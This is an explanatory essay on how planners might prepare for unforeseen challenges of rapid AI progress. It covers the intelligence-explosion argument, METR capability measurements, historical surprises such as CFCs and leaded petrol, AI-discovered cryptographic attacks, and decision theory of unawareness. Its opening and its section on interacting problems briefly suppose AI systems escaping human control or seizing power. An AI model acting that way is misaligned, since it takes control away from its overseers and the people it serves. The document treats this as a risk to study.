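# Preparing for unforeseen challenges of rapid AI progress: general capacities and work on named problems

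## What does it mean to prepare for a challenge nobody has listed?

Governments, companies and researchers who plan for advanced artificial intelligence mostly work from lists. A typical list includes AI systems that escape human control, pathogens designed with AI's help, and small groups that use AI to seize power. Each of these is a *listed challenge*, a problem already named in a published inventory. But if AI speeds up science and technology as much as some researchers expect, some of the resulting problems will not be on any list. Work on that possibility draws on AI governance, decision theory and the study of disasters. Planners must decide how to divide their effort between capacities that would help in almost any crisis, such as competent institutions or extra time to decide, and solutions to problems that people can already describe.

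The concern about speed starts from the *intelligence explosion*, meaning very fast growth in AI capability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this growth would probably pack a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. When they wrote, it was on course to grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models was rising about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which models used it about tenfold. While AI contributes little, its growth barely changes the total. But if AI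 and human researchers contributed equally in one year, then on the same trends they would together contribute about thirteen times as much the next year, nearly all of it from AI.

Technology advances more slowly than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard growth model and find that a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, close to doubling every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for drug trials, laboratory equipment and other things that more thinking cannot speed up. Research effort still grows ten million-fold in their conservative scenario, so the conclusion holds even if the inputs are wrong by a large margin. It would fail if AI never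 matched human researchers across the board, or if physical experiments held research back much more than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

Measurements from late 2026 show faster progress than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They used a time horizon that doubled roughly every seven months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined this common measure as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. At METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier chart showed time horizons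 doubling every four months, and that the new version, which adds much longer tasks, shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind the trend, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

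The other measurement comes from inside a laboratory. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

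### Known risks and unknown unknowns

A *known risk* is an event that planners can describe and whose odds they can estimate from experience. House fires are an example, since insurers have enough past cases to set a price. A *known unknown* is an event that planners can describe but whose likelihood or size they cannot reliably estimate. Specialists can picture the release of an engineered pathogen in detail, for instance, but they have too few past cases to estimate how likely it is.

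An *unknown unknown* is a possible development that nobody making the plan has thought of. Naming a current one would turn it into a known unknown, so examples have to come from the past. A government planning in 1925 for threats to its banks could not have listed an attack over a computer network.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former US Secretary of Defense, popularised these phrases. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) apply them to mobile phone networks in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*. They conclude that a strategy that relies mainly on listing damaging events is unlikely to succeed. Designers should instead assume as little as possible about the conditions a network will meet, and make sure the network still works when those assumptions fail. Their goal is *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock, recover and adapt, whatever the cause.

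Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on who is planning. A hazard can be familiar to a few specialists and still surprise a ministry that never asked them. Some hazards that later look unforeseeable are of this kind, and wider consultation would find them.

### Four ways to be missing from a list

Even a planner who consults everyone will leave things out, for reasons that differ in how much extra diligence would help.

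The most obvious reason a challenge goes unlisted is that nobody has imagined the technology behind it. In 1925 nobody knew that genes consist of DNA, so no planner could have listed gene synthesis as a route to new pathogens. Better forecasting helps little with such challenges, because they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

In other cases, people foresee the technology but miss a use or a side effect. For example, people usually plan for nuclear fusion as a source of clean energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Working this out takes only a few lines of physics, but someone has to think of doing it.

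Known problems can also interact in ways that no one expected, partly because there are so many possible combinations. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort their challenges under nine headings before they come to the unknown ones. That makes 36 pairs and 84 sets of three, and the paper discusses only a few. In one, concentrating advanced AI development in a single project might relieve the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also put more power in fewer hands. In another, giving AI systems legal rights might leave them with less reason to seize power, but might also rule out some of the techniques that developers use to align them with human interests. Although each of these problems is already known, somebody who worked on only one of them could easily make another worse.

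Lastly, a conceptual discovery can change what counts as a problem. Industrial animal farming developed openly over the past century. Whether it counts as one of that century's challenges depends on how much animal suffering matters, and people have changed their minds about that more through argument than through invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven research to bring more such changes, in ethics and the study of consciousness among other fields, and they think conceptual advances are even harder to predict than new technologies. Such a discovery might also overturn earlier conclusions about where to direct effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this possibility in a note, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "crucial consideration."

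A more careful list would probably include many side effects and interactions, but few unimagined technologies or conceptual discoveries. Preparation for those has to be of a kind that does not depend on the list.

### The argument for general preparation

*General preparation* means building capacities meant to help with many challenges, including ones nobody has thought of. *Targeted preparation* is work on one listed challenge. These are two ends of a scale. A vaccine against a single strain of influenza sits near the targeted end. A stockpile of good masks works against many airborne pathogens, including some not yet identified. A system for detecting and tracking new pathogens helps with a wider range of diseases, and a health agency that can hire experts quickly would also be useful after a nuclear accident. An extra year before a decision is due sits near the general end. *Transfer*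 is how much preparation made for one purpose helps with a different problem. For example, masks bought for one airborne disease transfer well to others, but they would not help against a coup.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenge* for a development whose handling significantly changes the value of present and future life. Their list of grand challenges ends with unknown unknowns, where they write that technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". They support this by imagining a century's ideas arriving between 1925 and 1935. They favour improving decision-making in general, which would help with many challenges at once, including unlisted ones that are hard to prepare for in any other way.

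Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals are quite specific. Governments could let civil servants on sensitive work use the most powerful AI models, which British and American officials could not easily do in March 2025. Agencies could pay more for experts in AI policy and information security. Developers could build AI tools that check arguments or make forecasts. The people involved could also agree beforehand on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Besides these general preparations, MacAskill and Moorhouse want early targeted work on space law and the treatment of digital minds, though they accept that some problems can wait for more capable AI.

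The argument needs three premises: unlisted challenges matter, general capacities transfer to them, and people can build those capacities in time.

The premise about importance needs care, because "most of them" counts technologies, and a technology can be new and unforeseen without posing much of a challenge. The importance of unlisted developments depends on how much of the total harm or lost benefit they account for. Matthiesen and colleagues consider a system that chooses its behaviour to minimise its average loss. They prove that a rare event's contribution to that average shrinks towards zero in proportion to the event's probability, so the system gains almost nothing by preparing for it. However, the proof holds the size of the loss fixed while the probability falls. Undescribed events can still deserve attention if some of them would be enormous, or if there are so many that their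 small probabilities add up. Both reasons can support general preparation, since a compressed century would bring a great many developments and a grand challenge is by definition large.

General capacities could plausibly transfer to unlisted challenges because technology can speed up tenfold while people go on thinking, arguing and learning at the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If slow and hurried decisions are the bottleneck for every problem, easing it should help with whatever arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. But this is one participant's recollection of one crisis, and it supports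 only one general capacity, having more time. Transfer is harder to argue for when the challenge is a conceptual discovery. If the discovery shows that an aim is mistaken, competent officials with good advisers may only get better at pursuing that aim, unless their competence includes a readiness to change their minds.

The premise about time is the most doubtful. Political terms run for years, and treaties can take years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even in the Covid emergency, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will do research so well that a company would rather keep it than the best human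 researchers in the world. They also infer an acceleration from METR's assessment. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that acceleration at under 4%. By contrast, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures in its own internal work, which would give institutions more time.

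AI might help build the missing capacities, but it has so far progressed least in the kind of work they need. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful; the models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If time is as short as Lifland and colleagues think, the most valuable general measures are those that need no new institution, such as giving officials access to AI models or agreeing on a trigger.

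The opposing view is that general preparation is too vague to carry out or to check. An official told to improve collective reasoning would not know how to begin, unlike one told to buy ten million masks. Nobody can hold a drill for an event that nobody can describe, and a government could spend money on general preparation for years without learning whether it had achieved anything.

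## What did past technologies bring that nobody foresaw, and what helped?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a compressed century, in which everything people discovered, invented and argued for between 1925 and 2025 arrives by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929, and 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

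A careful planner in 1925 could have listed some of the harms that technology would cause. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Governments signed a ban on the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in June 1925, and doctors were already warning about lead in petrol. But nobody had yet discovered penicillin or put CFCs in a refrigerator, so the planner could not have listed antibiotic resistance or the ozone hole.

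Even so, some work under way in 1925 later helped. The Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson was building instruments to measure ozone high in the atmosphere, because he hoped ozone would help explain the weather. Anyone who funded more of his work would have been preparing for a problem sixty years away without knowing what it was.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors proposed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) instead. They checked for the dangers they knew about and found that CFCs did not burn and were barely toxic. CFCs were also so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down, which seemed like another advantage.

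That stability caused the harm. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using a very sensitive detector he had invented, found a CFC in the air all along the Atlantic. He thought it was harmless. The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurement and wondered where the gas would end up. In 1974 he and Mario Molina concluded that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

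Even then, nobody foresaw the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland's theory implied gradual thinning over many decades. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by more than a third, mostly within ten years. The models had left out how chlorine compounds interact with clouds that form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These clouds convert harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. Farman's group could recognise the fall because staff at Halley had been measuring ozone with one of Dobson's instruments since the 1950s, long before anyone had reason to worry about it.

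Governments responded fairly quickly. Several countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, states signed the Vienna Convention, which set up a forum for research and negotiation on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemicals. They used that forum to agree on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The protocol committed them to halving CFC production, and they later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out.

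Scientists found the problem with CFCs mainly through general capacities, since neither the basic chemistry nor the long ozone record began as work on CFCs. Limits on named substances and the substitutes that chemical companies developed were targeted work, and they did most to solve the problem. The Vienna Convention falls between general and targeted work, because countries negotiated it with one hazard in mind but left open which chemicals they would have to control.

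Luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, an ozone hole might have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

A compressed century would also have made the ozone record much less useful. On the thought experiment's timetable, Midgley proposes CFCs in the spring of 1925 and Farman's paper appears at the start of 1931. Antarctica would still have only one spring a year, so Farman's group would have three springs to compare instead of 28. CFCs would also still take years to drift up to the stratosphere, and the industry would be far larger by the time the damage showed.

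### Nuclear weapons

The people who foresaw the atomic bomb badly underestimated one of its effects and missed another, even though few technologies have had better early warning. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. He saw that it could lead to a weapon, so he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to the danger.

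The designers of the American hydrogen bomb underestimated fallout, although Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had warned in 1940 that wind would spread radioactive material from a bomb. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because a form of lithium they had assumed would stay inert fed the explosion. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap, more than 150 kilometres away, and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. When the boat returned to port, Japanese newspapers reported the crew's illness and university scientists analysed the ash. Within weeks fallout was an international issue. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

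The effect they missed was nuclear winter. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks were studying what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere when they realised that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that the smoke could cool whole continents, using methods that some of them had developed to study volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms. Scientists still argue about how severe the cooling would be. No treaty deals with it directly. Nuclear arsenals began to shrink a few years later, but there were many other reasons for that.

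Independent scientists and a free press exposed the danger of fallout, but the test ban also needed targeted work on detecting secret explosions. The discovery of nuclear winter came almost entirely from basic science. An earlier targeted study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war, published by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1975, covered dust and ozone but left out smoke. Someone could have worked out the effect of smoke sooner, since people had watched cities burn in the 1940s.

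### Leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance

Midgley also found, in 1921, that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the compound, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended that the government keep studying the question. The government did not, and for about forty years most of the research came from a laboratory that the industry paid for.

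The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that research. While measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from modern industry contaminated almost everything he handled. In 1965 he argued that people's lead levels were far above natural ones. The United States began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to reduce smog. A national health survey then found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. This finding helped persuade regulators to tighten the limits in 1985. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Much of the benefit in this case therefore came from general capacities, with accidental help from targeted work on smog.

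Antibiotic resistance also had an early and prominent warning. In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, said that bacteria exposed to too little of the drug would become resistant. He imagined a man who treats his own sore throat with too small a dose and passes the resistant bacteria to his wife, who dies. By 1948 more than half of the staphylococcus strains that Mary Barber tested at a London hospital were resistant to penicillin.

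Fleming foresaw the danger of resistance but only some of its causes. He worried about doses that were too small, but the total amount of antibiotics people use has turned out to matter a great deal. From about 1950, farmers added to that total by feeding antibiotics to healthy animals to speed their growth. In 1959 Japanese researchers found that bacteria can also pass resistance to other species. A British committee recommended restricting antibiotics in animal feed in 1969, but the European Union did not end their use for growth until 2006, and the World Health Organization adopted a global action plan only in 2015. For decades, new antibiotics helped most. Developing them was targeted work, and its success probably made it easier to put off controlling the use of old ones.

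### Failing to foresee and failing to act

The delays in these histories fall in different places.

| Problem | First use | Clear warning | Broad response | Years to warning | Years from warning to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1928 | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 46 | 13 |
| Fallout from tests | 1945 | 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 | 9 |
| Nuclear winter | 1945 | 1982 | None aimed at it | 37 | – |
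| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1925 | US limits, 1973 | 2 | 48 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1941 | 1945 | Global action plan, 2015 | 4 | 70 |

Choosing other milestones would change the numbers but hardly change the pattern. With CFCs, most of the time passed before anyone knew there was a problem, whereas with leaded petrol and antibiotics, most of it passed afterwards.

These faults need different remedies. Better foresight would have changed little about leaded petrol, because Henderson had already warned of the danger. The United States lacked research independent of the industry and an agency able to act on a warning before the proof was complete. But even a powerful, independent agency would have had no reason to restrict CFCs in 1960. Only more research on the atmosphere could have revealed the danger of CFCs sooner. Monitoring, basic science and strong regulators are all general capacities,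 but a government may have one and lack the others.

If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, the time between warning and response would matter more. With research ten times faster, chemists might understand the danger of CFCs within five years of their first use. But if persuasion and negotiation still took thirteen years, the response would come after the decade was over.

### How far can famous cases be trusted?

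The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes, with fourteen case studies in 2001 and twenty more in 2013. Many of the cases involve neglected warnings. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The first volume's twelve lessons include keeping up long-term monitoring, removing institutional obstacles to action, and supporting a variety of technologies so that a bad surprise about one does less damage.

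Authors choose case studies like these for how they ended, so the cases tend to overstate how often new technologies cause unforeseen harm. Tens of thousands of synthetic chemicals came into use during the twentieth century, and few have become famous for causing harm. The same bias makes general preparation look more useful than it is. The Halley ozone record is well known because it revealed a crisis, but other stations have measured other things for decades without finding one, and those measurements cost money too. Case studies also leave out harms that nobody has discovered, which makes unforeseen harm look rarer than it is.

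In the agency's second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that regulators had acted against something harmless in only four. In many of the others, the risk was real or the evidence was still unsettled. This weakens the suspicion that most warnings are baseless, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings prove right, because the study covered only cases that critics had already disputed.

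Another way to avoid the bias is to choose the forecasters first and then look at what happened. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a study of this kind that he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people often call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored their stories, so it scored them on writing that had not made them famous.

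Of Asimov's unambiguous predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 23 were right and 29 wrong (44% right). Clarke got 129 right and 148 wrong (47%), and Heinlein 19 right and 41 wrong (32%). On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov scored 48% and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of seventeen right. Professional futurists did no better. A 2002 assessment judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* accurate. Assessors found that roughly half of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were correct, but among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

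Karnofsky concludes that this record is good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts about AI seriously. However, the scores measure only the share of predictions that came true. A forecaster could be right every time and still miss most of the important developments, so the scores reveal little about challenges that forecasters didn't list. They are more useful for judging targeted preparation, because they suggest that even thoughtful people's lists contain many things that will never happen.

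### Surprises from AI itself

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, more optimistic than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. The largest error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one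 in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Forecasters did better in other comparisons. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario with very fast progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, put actual progress on measurable trends at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%.

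All of these forecasts address questions that somebody had thought to ask, so their errors matter for unforeseen challenges mainly because they affect how much time there is to prepare. Todd traces many of his errors to early 2025, when he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last and set his forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Planners who did the same would have had less time than they had planned for.

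MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and cryptography is one of them. A surprise in cryptography in July 2026 did very little damage. It concerned HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let computers check who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

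HAWK's security depends on hiding a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found in HAWK's lattice until Claude found one. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker with this symmetry can recover the key by solving a standard lattice problem in about half as many dimensions as the scheme's size parameter. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of operations in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the size of the keys, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

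Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. No one had deployed HAWK, so no one had to replace any software. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says HAWK would otherwise have had a real chance of becoming a standard. Standardization was still some way off, because NIST (2026), the US standards agency that ran the competition, had announced in May that the current round of review would take about two years.

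The attack was only partly a surprise. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Cryptographers expect some candidates to fail, so they invite everyone to attack a scheme for years before anyone relies on it. This public review is a fairly general capacity because it works against attacks the organisers have not imagined, though it transfers only to problems with cryptographic designs.

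It also depends on people being able to check what AI finds. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it on a small version of the scheme. In the same project, Claude took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. That attack needs far too much computing power to run, and Anthropic needed two researchers for nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

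A flaw in a scheme already in use would do much more harm. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack, again found by Claude, on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST made these schemes official standards in August 2024 (The Hacker News, *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math*, 2026), and organisations are now moving their systems to them. The attack is not a practical threat. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few for the attack to work against the weakest versions of the standards.

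However, the group expects the attack to improve and does not know whether it will eventually threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to the new schemes, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. It also wants standards bodies to approve a wider variety of designs, even if some are less efficient. HAWK's designers had tried to make it as efficient as possible, and Ducas now thinks they went one step too far.

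## How can one plan rationally for events one cannot describe?

Engineers who design a system so that they can replace a broken encryption scheme do extra work before they know which scheme will fail, or how. Decision theorists have tried to determine when such preparation is worthwhile. Their standard method helps little at first because it starts from a complete list of what might happen.

### Why the standard method needs a full list

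The method is to maximise *expected utility*. A planner lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and judges how good the result of each action would be in each state. The planner then weights these values by the probabilities, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. In his proof, an action is a rule that assigns one result to each state, so each state must be described in enough detail to determine the result of every available action.

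*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example of what goes wrong when a model's states of the world leave something out. Someone can buy an umbrella, save the money, or invest it in Haiti, and the payoffs depend on the weather and on whether Haiti has a revolution.

| State | Umbrella | Savings | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, revolution | 5 | 0 | −100 |
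| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Dry, revolution | 6 | 8 | −100 |
| Dry, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |

An investor who has not thought of a revolution sees only two possible states, rain and dry. She can still assign payoffs to the umbrella and the savings, since they depend only on the weather, but the investment has no single payoff in either state. If she tacitly assumes that Haiti will stay calm, the investment pays 10 in any weather and beats both alternatives. But if rain and dry weather are equally likely, the umbrella is the better purchase once the chance of revolution exceeds about 4%. She would not find her mistake by forecasting the weather more carefully.

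An incomplete list of possible problems is sometimes harmless. A commuter who has driven a route many times knows roughly how long it takes, and her estimate already includes delays from roadworks or ambulances, even if she never listed them. A planner facing a decade unlike any other has no comparable experience to base an estimate on.

### Unawareness, zero probability and unknown odds

The investor's condition is *unawareness*, meaning that her model of the world leaves out a relevant possibility. Someone who gives a revolution a probability of zero has considered it and would bet heavily against it, while the unaware investor would never think of the bet. Dekel and colleagues suggest telling her that a revolution might or might not happen. The remark contains no information, so it should change nothing for anyone who has already considered revolutions, but it could change her decision.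 Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, uses choices alone to distinguish unawareness from the belief that an event is impossible. When choosing, a person who thinks an event impossible ignores what would follow if it happened but cares what follows if it does not, while an unaware person ignores both.

Unawareness also differs from not knowing the odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the known mixture, but with either urn they know that the ball will be red or black. Governments face a severe version of this problem under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or the model. An unaware planner, by contrast, has not thought of some of the possible events.

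Both conditions can make people cautious, so their behaviour alone may not show which one they are in. In 1998 Dekel and colleagues knew of no example that clearly separated the two. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, proposes separating them by looking at choices made over time.

Standard models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness at all. Dekel and colleagues prove this from three modest conditions:

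- Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Someone unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that she does not know.
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event, since to know it she would have to think of the event.

Suppose the investor is unaware of a revolution. By the first condition, she is also unaware of her unawareness. By the second, she therefore does not know that she does not know about her unawareness. But by the third, it is true in every state that she does not know about it. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know about her unawareness, which is a contradiction. It arises because the model uses one set of states both for the world as it is and for the world as she sees it.

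The third condition still allows her to know that she has overlooked *something*. Anyone who prepares for unknown unknowns is in that position.

### What a preference for flexibility reveals

The economist David Kreps found a way to study someone who suspects that her list of possible events is incomplete, without describing what she has overlooked. His 1979 theorem concerns choices between menus, sets of options from which she will choose later. *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps 1992) reinterpreted the theorem as a model of unforeseen events. Such a person won't want to fix all her future actions now, even for the circumstances she can foresee. What she would give up to keep each option open indicates what she thinks might happen.

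Kreps needed three axioms. The person can rank all the menus consistently. She never thinks a menu worse because someone has added an option to it. And if an extra option is worth nothing to her when she adds it to one menu, it is also worth nothing when she adds it to a longer menu that includes everything on the first. Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if she valued each menu A by the formula

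V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(a, s), taking the maximum over the options a in A.

Each *subjective state* s is a way she might later rank the options, u(a, s) is what option a would then be worth to her, and p(s) is the weight she gives that state. The formula assumes she will pick the best option on the menu once she knows which state she is in. The weights are not quite probabilities, because doubling a state's weight and halving all its utilities would leave her choices unchanged.

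Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for a dinner several months away and gives equal weight to two subjective states, or sets of tastes she might have by then. In the first, fish would be worth 10 to her and steak 4. In the second, fish would be worth 2 and steak 6. A restaurant that serves only fish is then worth 6, one that serves only steak is worth 5, and one that serves both is worth 8, because she would choose fish in the first state and steak in the second. If she were certain what she would want, the longer menu would be worth no more than the better of the two dishes. She can value the longer menu this way without being able to say what might make her want steak.

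Kreps's theorem does not determine which states a person has in mind. Someone who cares only about how many of three dishes (fish, steak and pasta) are on the menu might have three states in mind, each making a different dish worth 1 and the others worth nothing. Or she might have three states in which the dishes are worth 2, 1 and 0, with each dish taking each value once. Both versions rank menus by the number of dishes, and so does a version with six states, one for each possible ordering of the dishes. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how worried she is.

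Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and a coin toss between fish and steak is added. In the first version, the addition never beats everything already on the menu. The second version includes a state where steak is worth 2, fish 1 and pasta 0. In that state the new coin toss is worth 1.5 on average and the older items are worth 1 each, so only someone with the second set of states would value the addition. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the set of subjective states is essentially unique as long as each possible future ranking follows expected utility. A more uncertain person then has a larger set.

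They also dropped the axiom that adding options never makes a menu worse. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no desserts, and a parliament may not want to leave emergency powers to a successor it distrusts. In the new theorem, some states can count in favour of flexibility and others commitment, and the person's choices reveal which are which.

### The value of being able to revise

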